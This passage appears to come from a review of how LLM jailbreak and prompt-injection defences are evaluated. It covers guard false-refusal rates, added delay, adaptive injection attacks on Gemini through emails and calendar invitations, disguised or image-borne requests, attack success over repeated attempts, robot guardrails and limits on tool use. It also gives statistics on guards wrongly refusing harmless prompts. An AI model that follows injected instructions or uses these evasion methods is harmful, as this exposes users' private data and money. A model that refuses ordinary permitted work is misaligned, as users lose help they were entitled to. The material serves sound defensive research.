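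A judge this noisy is more useful for choosing which requests a second, slower judge should check. If the second judge catches 98% of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, about 35% of the requests flagged by both judges are harmful. The true figure would probably be lower, because a harmless request that misled the first judge may well mislead the second.

### How often defences refuse harmless prompts

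XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that uses "kill" to mean ending a computer process. In *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran XSTest on 16 defences, using Qwen3.5-4B and the older Llama-3.1-8B. They counted partial refusals as refusals. They also sent 200 harmful prompts.

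| Defence | Qwen3.5: harmless refused | Qwen3.5: harmful answered | Llama-3.1: harmless refused | Llama-3.1: harmful answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 3.7% | 8.0% | 2.5% |
| Refusal examples | 7.6% | 0.5% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| Self-Reminder | 4.8% | 1.0% | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Intention analysis | 23.2% | 2.6% | 32.4% | 0.5% |
| Self-Eval (self-examination) | 4.4% | 1.6% | 5.2% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

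The reminder was a reasonable trade-off on Qwen3.5, where it caused six more wrong refusals and prevented about five harmful replies. On Llama-3.1 it caused 35 more wrong refusals and prevented about one harmful reply. Differences of two or three points may be due to chance. For example, Self-Eval seems to reduce Llama's refusals, but it can only block replies, so it could not have caused the reduction.

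The harmful prompts were plainly worded, and both models usually refused them without a defence, so adding one could do little to increase refusals. The results are more useful for measuring false alarms than protection against jailbreaks.

*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested Self-Reminder on a diffusion language model, which fills in masked parts of a text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The model refused on average less than 1% of questions about science, maths and programming. On XSTest, though, the reminder raised the refusal rate by 8.3 percentage points, from 12.2%.

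Among the rails, Llama Guard did fairly well in *HE-Guardrail* (2026), wrongly rejecting 1.4% of ordinary prompts from AlpacaEval and 2.2% from OR-Bench, a larger collection of harmless prompts that look toxic. SelfDefend's judge did much worse with the direct question, flagging 22.1% of OR-Bench prompts in the guardrail survey by Wang and colleagues and 21.6% in the SelfGrader tests by Zhang and colleagues. The intent question lowered the rate to 8.6% in the SelfGrader tests.

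Results for the same defence can also vary widely between tests. Prompt Guard, which refused everything in the table above, flagged only 2.5% of OR-Bench in the SelfGrader tests. JBShield, which checks the model's activations for signs of a jailbreak, wrongly rejected one of 1,805 prompts in *HE-Guardrail*. Mia and colleagues, however, found that it refused 40% of XSTest on Qwen3.5 and 88% on Llama-3.1. The tests used different prompts, but gaps this large are probably due more to differences in thresholds and set-up.

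The type of suspicious wording also matters. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guard models and found that the ShieldGemma guards wrongly blocked far more than they missed. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) used harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injections. ShieldGemma flagged none of them, while IBM's Granite guard flagged 1.8% of those with one such word and 10.6% of those with three.

Real traffic gives a bank the best estimate of its false alarm rate. *PGuard* reports that versions of its guard intercepted between 3.7% and 5.1% of harmless text queries on average. At those rates, a million requests like the bank's would produce about 37,000 to 50,000 false alarms. Even if the guard caught every harmful request, only 2% to 3% of its alarms would be for harmful requests.

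### What each defence adds to the wait

The table compares the extra work each defence adds per message. The percentages for reminders, refusal examples, intention analysis and Self-Eval come from Mia and colleagues' XSTest runs. The other figures come from tests with different models and hardware, so only large differences between rows are meaningful.

| Mechanism | Extra model calls | Effect on the wait |
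|---|---|---|
| Code validator | None, or one per re-ask | Negligible without a re-ask |
| Self-Reminder | None | −7% on Qwen3.5, +8% on Llama-3.1 |
| Refusal examples | None | +9% on Qwen3.5, −3% on Llama-3.1 |
| Intention analysis | One | +128% on Qwen3.5, +15% on Llama-3.1 |
| Self-Eval | One | +1% on Qwen3.5, +6% on Llama-3.1 |
| SelfDefend's parallel judge | One | None for most ordinary prompts |
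| SelfGrader | Two gradings | About 0.8 seconds on Llama-3 |
| NeMo Guardrails, guard models | Four | +58%, or about half a second |
| NeMo Guardrails, three-stage dialogue | Two | About three times as long |
| Critique and rewrite | Two per round, plus a classifier check | Every call runs in sequence |
| RAIN | Many short continuations and checks | About four times as long |
| Progressive Self-Reflection | None, but a hidden check every 32 tokens | Grows with the number of checks |

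For Progressive Self-Reflection, Phan and colleagues warn that extra checks eventually add little safety.

A defence can shorten the average wait by refusing more prompts, because refusals take less time than answers. On Llama-3.1, JBShield averaged 11.0 seconds per prompt, compared with 13.6 seconds for no defence, but it refused 88% of the harmless prompts. Developers should therefore time completed answers separately.

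Mia and colleagues also gave an agent harmful tasks using three kinds of attack. Self-Eval increased the average time from 338 to 573 seconds for one, 33 to 104 for another and 122 to 503 for the third. An attacker could therefore increase the bank's computing bill without ever getting a harmful reply.

In Wang and colleagues' survey, a guard always added more delay when it ran after the reply than when it ran before it. Most guards added about half a second or less. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, was among the slowest but also gave the lowest attack success rate.

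*DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs a check alongside the generator, as SelfDefend does, but with several steps. One branch converts the request into a structured summary, rebuilds the request from the summary alone and looks for missing information, which may indicate a disguise. Another branch judges the original request. The method wrongly flagged 2.2% of requests in AlpacaEval and 1.6% in OR-Bench.

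### Who refused the attack

When a guarded assistant refuses an attack, the generator might have refused it anyway. Wang and colleagues found that, on average across nine kinds of attack, 23.7% of attacks succeeded against Llama-3-8B with no guardrail. When Llama Guard checked the prompts, it blocked about 30% of the attacks, but the success rate fell only to 22.7%, so nearly all the attacks it blocked would have failed without it.

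Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, measured how many of a system's refusals come from the guard. They used WildGuard, a guard model that reads only text. When it blocks a request, the software returns a fixed message and never calls the generator. The researchers could therefore count the guard's blocks exactly by searching for that message. A judge model counted the generator's own refusals among the remaining replies. The guard's share is

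guard's blocks / (guard's blocks + generator's refusals)

The test used two vision-language models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, and harmful requests disguised as code to complete or as formal logic. Each of the four combinations of model and disguise had 100 prompts. In one version of the test, the guard read the disguised prompt, as it would in real use. In the other, it read the plain request behind the disguise, which a real defender never receives.

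The first three columns of figures below are for the guard reading the disguised prompt. The last three give the share of harmful replies.

| Model and disguise | Guard's blocks | Generator's refusals | Guard's share | No guard | Guard reads disguised prompt | Guard reads plain request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, code | 28 | 34 | 45% | 57% | 48% | 1% |
| InternVL3, logic | 30 | 44 | 41% | 39% | 25% | 1% |
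| Pixtral, code | 28 | 35 | 44% | 60% | 44% | 1% |
| Pixtral, logic | 30 | 43 | 41% | 51% | 31% | 1% |

With the plain request, the guard blocked 98 prompts in every combination and the generator refused about one more, so the guard's share of refusals rose to 99%. The benefit credited to the guard, measured as the fall in harmful replies compared with no guard, rose from 9–20 percentage points to 38–59. The guard, generators and attacks were the same in both versions.

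The guard's share of refusals can overstate how much harm it prevents. In the first row, it blocked 28 prompts but reduced harmful replies by only nine, so most of the 28 would probably have failed anyway. The counts in that row total 110 for 100 prompts. Separate judges scored refusal and harm, so some replies must have counted as both.

Zhang and colleagues then put plainly worded requests into pictures, with only a neutral instruction in the text. WildGuard had blocked all 100 requests as text, but it never receives images, so it blocked no pictures, harmful or harmless. With InternVL3, the system still refused 91 of the 100 harmful requests, and the generator made all of those refusals. A guard that reads images produced 99 of the 100 refusals in its own test. Refusal rates alone would make the two guards look similar, but on Pixtral, which answers many such requests, harmful replies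 fell from 60% to 2% with the image-reading guard and stayed near 60% with the text-only ones.

The choice of text also changed the results for ECSO, the method that describes a picture in words and answers again. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with the code disguise, its credited benefit was 63 points when its internal prompts contained the plain request and 3 points, which could be chance, when they contained the disguised one. In tests on the two open models, the large effects came from the step that writes the new answer, because the model was then answering an undisguised request that it could easily refuse. The researchers had instead predicted that the plain request would help mainly by improving the harm verdict.

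This mistake is easy to make because testing software may store only one prompt for each example, or both the plain and disguised versions without marking which is which. Zhang and colleagues examined the code of four other test frameworks and a benchmark and found similar risks, but they found no published results inflated by the mistake.

In NeMo Guardrails' 200-prompt test, the same two rails raised the share of harmful prompts blocked by 73 percentage points for text-davinci-003 and by about 6 for gpt-3.5-turbo, which refused most of them by itself. The rails stopped about 96% of the harmful prompts that text-davinci-003 missed and 86% of those that gpt-3.5-turbo missed, but gpt-3.5-turbo missed only seven, too few for the difference to mean much. A bank with a well-trained generator should see a gain closer to 6 points on similar prompts.

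The NeMo results don't show how many of the refusals came from the rails. The input rail runs before the generator, so it could have produced most of gpt-3.5-turbo's 99 refusals while preventing only six harmful replies.

### Guardrails on household robots

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, scored protection, false alarms and delay together. An embodied agent is a model that controls a robot, here in a simulated home. The researchers used GPT-4o to plan the actions and tested six guardrails with 300 safe tasks and 300 unsafe ones, such as starting a fire, each under five kinds of jailbreak. The table shows some of the results. "Bypass" means the guardrail never intervened, and "hazard" means the harm happened in the simulation.

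| Guardrail | What it checks | Bypass | Hazard | Safe tasks wrongly stopped | Time relative to no guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | – | 47.7% | – | 1.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, text only | The instruction | 40.0% | 20.1% | 2.7% | About 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, text only | The finished plan | 44.4% | 21.2% | 21.7% | About 1 |
| AgentSpec | Each action, by fixed rules | 80.5% | 35.6% | 3.4% | 1.03 |
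| RoboSafe | Each action, with a language model | 7.2% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 4.45 |

RoboSafe had by far the lowest hazard rate, but it hardly distinguished attacks from safe tasks, stopping 93% of the former and 91% of the latter. The robot completed only 11% of its safe tasks with RoboSafe, compared with 65% without a guardrail. Llama Guard, applied to the instruction, stopped fewer attacks but distinguished them from safe tasks much better.

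More than half of the attacks caused no harm even without a guardrail. Some of these may have failed because the robot was unable to carry them out, since the unguarded robot also failed at about a third of its safe tasks. A more capable robot might carry out more of the attacks.

The two measures of protection can also diverge. RoboGuard, which makes the robot plan again when it finds a problem, had a bypass rate of 82% but a hazard rate of only 24%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the replanning. But the guardrail intervened in only 18% of the attacks, so some of the 24-point fall in the hazard rate must have another cause, perhaps variation between runs.

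Giving Llama Guard the robot's camera image as well as the plan raised its bypass rate from 44% to 66% and lowered its false positive rate from 22% to 12%. The image seems to have made the guard less likely to flag any plan, harmful or harmless. A guard that reads images can therefore cover attacks that a text-only guard never receives, as in Zhang and colleagues' test, but still be worse at judging text.

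Fixed rules took almost no time to check, a single call to a trained guard took less than a second per task, and RoboSafe, which calls a language model repeatedly, took 23 seconds. Wang and colleagues rank the guardrails by averaging five scores with equal weight, which puts Llama Guard's check of the instruction first. The owner of a robot that handles a gas stove might reasonably give the hazard rate more weight.

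### What a fair test reports

The bank should send every attack to the generator alone, then to the complete system, and record whether the guard or the generator refused. The difference in harmful replies between the two runs measures the guard's benefit, and the record of refusals shows how much the bank depends on the generator. If the bank switches to a cheaper generator, it will have to repeat both runs.

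The harmless prompts should include ordinary customer messages and suspicious-looking ones, with separate results for each. The test also has to be large enough to detect a low false positive rate. In the test of LLM Self Defense, GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged none of its 50 benign replies, but a judge with a true false positive rate of almost 6% would produce the same result one time in twenty. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the bank would need to test about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

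The report should give the number of added model calls and the delay, with separate times for completed answers, refusals and attacks. It should also state whether the defence received the disguised or the plain request, and whether it received any pictures, the reply, and any plans or tool calls. In one of Mia and colleagues' agent tests, Self-Eval reduced harmful final replies to zero while 94% of the agent's plans were still unsafe. If the bank's assistant can move money, a check on the final reply may come after the transfer.

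## Results against attackers who adapt to the defence

In a static test, each attack gets one try and counts as stopped if it fails. A fraudster whose hidden instruction fails against a bank's assistant can reword it and try again, keeping whatever came closest to working, while the defence stays the same. Static tests therefore tend to overstate protection, especially if the developers tuned the defence on attacks like those in the test.

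*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* tested defences against both fixed and adaptive attacks. With the small model Qwen3-4B, the most successful fixed attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the adaptive attacks ran only on cases where the model was vulnerable.

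### What repeated attempts add

Suppose a single attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Even if a defence fails only 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 500 independent attempts has a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.99^500) of succeeding at least once.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
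|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.3% |
| 10% | 65.1% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If the bank could limit an attacker to ten attempts, a 1% failure rate would give the attacker a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once. The same protection over 500 attempts would require a defence that fails only about once in 5,000. A limit is much easier to build than such a defence, but it has to apply to the attacker, not just to an account. A jailbreaker can open several accounts, and someone who sends a letter to 500 customers gets 500 attempts even if the assistant reads each letter only once. If the bank uses a publicly available model and guard, an attacker can also practise on private copies and send the bank only the version that works.

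Real success rates differ from the formula's because some targets are harder than others. VentureBeat reports figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety document Anthropic released with the model in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, that chance would have passed 99% after 24. In a restricted coding environment, the same attack failed all 200 times. A developer therefore can't use the risk measured in one setting to calculate the risk in another.

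### Hidden instructions in Gemini's emails and calendars

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes tests that Google DeepMind ran on its own models. In the simulated task, a user has been chatting with Gemini, and the conversation contains private information such as a passport number. The user then asks Gemini to summarise an email or calendar invitation. An attacker wrote the email or invitation and put an instruction in it. The attack succeeds if Gemini calls a tool in a way that passes the private information to the attacker.

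The attacker sees neither the conversation nor the private information, so the same text must work in many conversations. Shi and colleagues used three automated attacks, Actor Critic, Beam Search and TAP, which revise a text based on how well earlier versions worked. They scored each text on 500 conversations not used in the search. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash with no defence, at least one of the three attacks succeeded in more than 70% of the conversations in every setting they tried. Producing a highly successful text cost less than $10.

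They then tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0, using calendar invitations and passport numbers. For the static test, they ran the search against the undefended model and added the defence afterwards. For the adaptive test, they ran the search with the defence in place. The table gives the success rate of the best attack of each kind. Without a defence, the three attacks succeeded 97% to 100% of the time in this setting.

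| Defence | How it works | Best static attack | Best adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | The prompt describes injections and gives examples, ahead of the untrusted text | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | Markers run through the untrusted text, and the prompt says not to trust instructions there | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing | Another model rewords the untrusted text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
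| Warning | An instruction after the untrusted text says not to reveal private information | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Perplexity filter | Software flags text that a language model finds improbable | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-reflection | The same model judges whether an injection took place | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Retrieved data classifier | A separate model judges the untrusted text and the response | 68.2% | 14.8% |
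| User instruction classifier | A separate model judges the response against the user's request alone | 0.4% | 3.0% |

The adaptive attack matched or beat the static one in 16 of the 24 pairings of eight defences with three attacks. Shi and colleagues suspect that in the other eight, the defence gave the search misleading feedback without making the system safe. A developer should test against both adaptive and static attacks, because an attacker would use whichever works better. Against the retrieved data classifier, the adaptive attacks succeeded at most 14.8% of the time, but a text prepared against the undefended model succeeded 68.2% of the time.

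Self-reflection applies the self-examination used in LLM Self Defense to injections. All three attacks succeeded more often once they could adapt to it. Actor Critic's success rate rose from 44.2% to 54.6%, Beam Search's from 21.2% to 66.2%, and TAP's from 18.0% to 26.0%. The defence still stopped some attacks, since nearly all of them had worked without it, but these success rates are too high for a bank to let an assistant read letters from strangers.

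Self-reflection had looked much better in earlier tests. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, with static attacks sent by email, it detected 98.7% to 100% of the attack texts and wrongly flagged 2% of emails without an injection. On the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash, it detected only 65% to 88%, with no false alarms, but these detection rates include texts that the model would have ignored anyway. Of the attacks that would have succeeded on Flash, self-reflection caught 91% to 99%.

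Some of the difference between the two generations may come from the wording of the defence. Shi and colleagues tried three descriptions of prompt injection in the self-reflection prompt, and detection ranged from 22.8% to 81.6%. Results for other defences also changed between generations. Spotlighting had cut the success rate of static attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash to 3% or less, but 75.2% of the best static attacks succeeded against it on Gemini 2.0. The earlier tests used emails and the later ones calendar invitations, so the model may not explain the whole change. Shi and colleagues conclude that developers must repeat the evaluation for every new model version.

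The researchers also tried to detect injections from the model's attention weights, which show the parts of the text it is drawing on. On Gemma-2-9B, a smaller Google model, the detector at a sensitive setting caught 87% of Beam Search attacks and 69% of Actor Critic attacks, but wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary emails.

### Which defences did better, and where they were placed

The user instruction classifier did best, and it is the only one of the eight whose judge never reads the untrusted text. For example, if a customer asks the bank's assistant to summarise a letter and the assistant tries to send a passport number somewhere, the judge can detect that the action doesn't fit the request without reading the letter.

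An attacker can still mislead this judge through the tool call, which may contain text, but the injection has to make the generator write the misleading text. Attacks aimed at the judge worked this way against Vicuna, where having the judge read only the reply gave no protection. The Gemini attacks had to produce one exact tool call, which may have left less room for text that could persuade the judge.

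The test also favoured the classifier, because the attacker's action never resembled what the user had asked for. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for work emails to be forwarded to a work account, and an injection that sends them to the attacker instead. The classifier could miss this attack because the request and the call both involve forwarding emails. At the bank, a customer might ask the assistant to pay an invoice whose hidden text changes the account number. The classifier may also flag legitimate calls that look unrelated to the request, but Shi and colleagues did not measure how often that happens.

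The Warning defence is only an instruction, yet the best adaptive attack against it succeeded 10.8% of the time, compared with 98.4% against in-context learning. Shi and colleagues see the main difference in the position of the instruction. They had tested position directly on Gemini 1.5 Flash with the Actor Critic attack:

| Text added to the prompt | Position | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.4% |
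| Description of injections | In the system instruction | 98.2% |
| Description and one example each of a successful and a failed attack | In the system instruction | 89.6% |
| Description and four examples of each | In the system instruction | 91.6% |
| Description of injections | After the email | 63.4% |
| Description and one example of a failed attack | After the email | 19.8% |

Moving the same description from the system instruction to after the email cut attack success by about 35 percentage points, more than any number of examples did in the original position. It also worsened the model's summaries of harmless emails, with an automatic quality score falling from 0.29 to 0.20 and then to 0.12 as Shi and colleagues strengthened the text after the email. The attacks did not adapt to the defence, so these results are better evidence of where to put an instruction than of how much protection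 to expect from it.

The Warning also has a practical drawback, because it forbids the model to reveal private information and a customer may want the assistant to send account details to an accountant. Shi and colleagues think that both the Warning and the classifiers may be fitted too closely to a test in which the attacker wants a single extra tool call.

For Gemini 2.5, Google DeepMind added adversarial training to teach the model to continue the user's task when the retrieved text contained an injection. Attack success fell by about 47 percentage points on average across three attacks and two settings, but the gains were uneven. For calendar invitations, Beam Search's success rate fell from 98.6% to 0%, while TAP's fell only from 100% to 94.6%.

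Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness without adaptive attacks. They had first tested 1,799 prompts with attack texts made for Gemini 2.0, which succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. When they added the Warning to Gemini 2.5, TAP's success rate fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the Warning on Gemini 2.0, the rate was 10.8%, so the training seems to have helped, but the Warning had the larger effect in this setting.

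### Stronger attackers and newer models

Other researchers soon reported similar failures. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of twelve published defences. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such results, including this one.

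Kurakin and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, then tested models from 2026 on 100 simulated tasks. An automated attacker had up to 320 attempts per task to make the model call a tool unrelated to the user's request. The table gives the share of tasks on which the attacker succeeded. The Gemini models ran without the defences that Google normally places around them.

| Model under attack | Within 150 attempts | Within 320 attempts |
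|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted far better than the others, but more attempts made it less secure. The attacker succeeded on 13% of tasks with 150 attempts and 34% with 320. If the chance of success per attempt had stayed constant, the second figure would have been about 26%. The difference suggests that the attacker was learning, although 100 tasks are too few to be sure.

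The result also depended on which model ran the attack. In the table, Gemini 4 Argon was both the attacker and the target. When three weaker Gemini models attacked it, they succeeded on none of the 100 tasks within 150 attempts. A developer with access to only those weaker models would have reported a perfect defence. A report of an adaptive test should therefore state the attacker's capability as well as the number of attempts.

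The attacker's goals in this test were mostly harmless, such as recording a false blood pressure reading in a health app. Kurakin and colleagues chose them so that a model could not pass just by recognising a dangerous action. The rates therefore measure how well a model keeps to its user's instructions. They are not estimates of successful theft, because a model that follows a harmless hidden instruction might still refuse to send a passport number to a stranger. However, a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to a harmful action.

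Developers' own figures for 2026 are mostly much lower. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), injections succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. On the same benchmark, the success rates within 15 attempts were 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

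iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports comparable results from Gray Swan, a safety company that says it funds its public tests itself. Within 15 attacks, an injection succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, with Anthropic's models close behind Gemini.

These rates and those of Kurakin and colleagues can both be right, because 15 attempts are far fewer than 320 and the goals differ. If the 15 attacks were also written in advance, the test measures persistence but not adaptation. Kurakin and colleagues note that attacks carried over from Gray Swan's public competition, which people had written against other models, succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's latest models have also saturated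 the commonly used robustness tests, so OpenAI trained a model to search for new weaknesses before release. A very low attack success rate on an established benchmark is now weak evidence that a determined attacker would fail.

### Whether layers help

Shi et al. and Kurakin et al. answer these results with defence in depth. They argue that each layer makes success rarer, which makes attacks take more effort and raises the chance that somebody notices. Suppose 10% of attacks on the bank's assistant succeed, and a second layer stops nine out of ten of those. The success rate per attempt falls to 1%. If the bank allows ten attempts, the attacker's overall chance of success drops from 65.1% to 9.6%. With 500 attempts, the chance is still 99.3%, so the second layer hardly helps. Layers and limits on attempts therefore work much better in combination.

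A layer of safeguards can add little protection against an attacker who can make many attempts. For Claude Opus 4.6, safeguards lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, a real reduction that still left the attacker more likely than not to succeed.

Kurakin and colleagues also attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's outside defences switched on. Using GLM-5.3 as the attacker and at most 25 attempts, they succeeded on 6 of 80 tasks. This is far below the 99% in the table, but the tasks were different and the attacker was weaker and had fewer attempts, so the comparison doesn't show how much the outside defences contributed.

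Anthropic reports that safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved how Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests, both in single messages and in longer conversations. These results cover harmful requests from users, not injections that adapt to the instructions.

Evading one check in a layered defence may not help an attacker get past the whole defence. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a guard with several checks, including one that compares prompts with known jailbreaks. When the researchers reworded jailbreaks to evade that comparison, more of them got past it, but the guard as a whole detected slightly more than before. The researchers suggest that the rewording weakened features that another check relied on. In a separate test, they found no injection that reliably manipulated the guard's decisions.

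That is encouraging, as were SelfGrader's adaptive tests, but the rewording targeted only one of the checks, and the injections followed established patterns. An attacker who can observe the final decision can search for a text that passes every check. The bank example also assumes that the layers fail independently, but the failures of a generator and its judge are often correlated.

### Updating a guard from live traffic

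A defence can also adapt. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a guard that Sangfor Technologies, a company in Shenzhen, has been updating this way since April 2026. An update goes through five steps:

1. **Finding a failure.** Staff collect new jailbreaks from customers, internal tests and published research. Software also looks for traffic unlike the training data, and passes a group of similar conversations to staff once it has at least 30.
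2. **Confirming it.** Staff decide whether the guard really has a gap and prepare examples, which takes about two hours.
3. **Writing training data.** Language models produce about 4,000 examples, half of them harmful and half harmless.
4. **Selecting from it.** Software checks the examples and keeps all those that the current guard gets wrong or is unsure about, along with some of the easier ones.
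5. **Retraining.** The system trains a new guard on the selected examples from this and all earlier rounds. The new guard goes into use if its F1 score reaches 0.95 on the new threat and falls by no more than 0.05 on any earlier one.

If the new guard narrowly misses the target, it goes through a further stage of training. A round takes 16 hours, or 24 with the extra stage, while Sangfor's staff take 40 to 90 hours by hand. In two months, the system closed 14 of 15 new gaps. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. The system failed twice to fix that gap before staff took over.

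The harmless examples matter as much as the harmful ones. Before its updates, the guard caught 97% of harmful role-play prompts but also flagged 67% of the harmless ones. After the relevant update, it caught 98% and flagged fewer than 2%. Ming and colleagues also recreated three published jailbreak methods that were not used in training. The guard's F1 scores on these rose from between 0.71 and 0.82 at the start to between 0.92 and 0.97 after the sixth update.

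These are still static tests, because nobody adapted an attack to the updated guard. The stated times also start only when staff examine a failure, so they exclude the period when an attack works but nobody has noticed. An automated attacker making a few hundred attempts could well finish within that period. For the bank, updating the guard would mainly limit how long other fraudsters can reuse a successful jailbreak.

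When a defence learns from live traffic, an attacker could send misleading messages to spoil its training data. Ming and colleagues keep the human confirmation step to guard against this. Their system also handles only single requests or single exchanges, so stopping an attack spread over a long conversation would require another defence.

### Limits on what tools may do

The remaining defence is to assume that an attacker will sometimes control the model, and to limit what the model can then do. A £500 cap on transfers would block large thefts but not smaller ones. Allowing transfers only to payees the customer has already approved would also stop small transfers to a new account.

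*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) compares its proposed design with prompted guardrails in a simulation. The design combines fixed rules on tool use with human approval and taint tracking, which labels data from untrusted sources and follows where it goes. The simulation scores the harm of each attack from 0 to 10.

The guardrails worked well against a single disguised injection, which succeeded 63% of the time with no defence, 29% with an instruction in the prompt, and 6.6% with spotlighting and a detector. When the attacker had up to 25 attempts, the success rate reached 100% against every guardrail, and the average harm was 6.69, the same as with no defence. Part of this result comes from the simulation's assumption that guardrails weaken with each attempt. But the guardrails would have done badly even without that assumption, because 25 independent attempts at 6.6%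 each have an 82% chance of at least one success.

With the proposed limits on tools, average harm over the 25 attempts was 0.23. Even when the simulated attacker had complete control of the model, average harm was 0.69 and no severe action took place. The attacker still achieved something in 23.1% of those cases, but the limits kept the damage small. Adding guardrails to the limits reduced the success rate of single injections to 0.3%, but it did not improve the worst case, and the assistant completed 4.5% fewer ordinary tasks.

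The protection depends on whether someone can write the rules. A list of approved payees is easy to write, but an assistant that answers questions does most of its harm in words, and limits on its tools don't stop it from giving bad advice or writing a phishing email. Strict rules also make an assistant less useful, and each request for human approval gives an attacker a chance to deceive the person who reviews it.

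There is little evidence yet on how well such limits withstand strong adaptive attacks on real systems. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* tried a hand-made attack, which did no better than the standard one, and proposes a harder test. The attacker would know the rules, optimise the attack against them, try to make untrusted data look trusted, and try to persuade the person who approves exceptions. Testers would measure attack success, how many ordinary tasks the assistant completes, and how often it asks for approval. According to the paper, nobody knew as of June 2026 whether rules on actions would keep attack success near zero under those conditions or fail as the earlier defences had.
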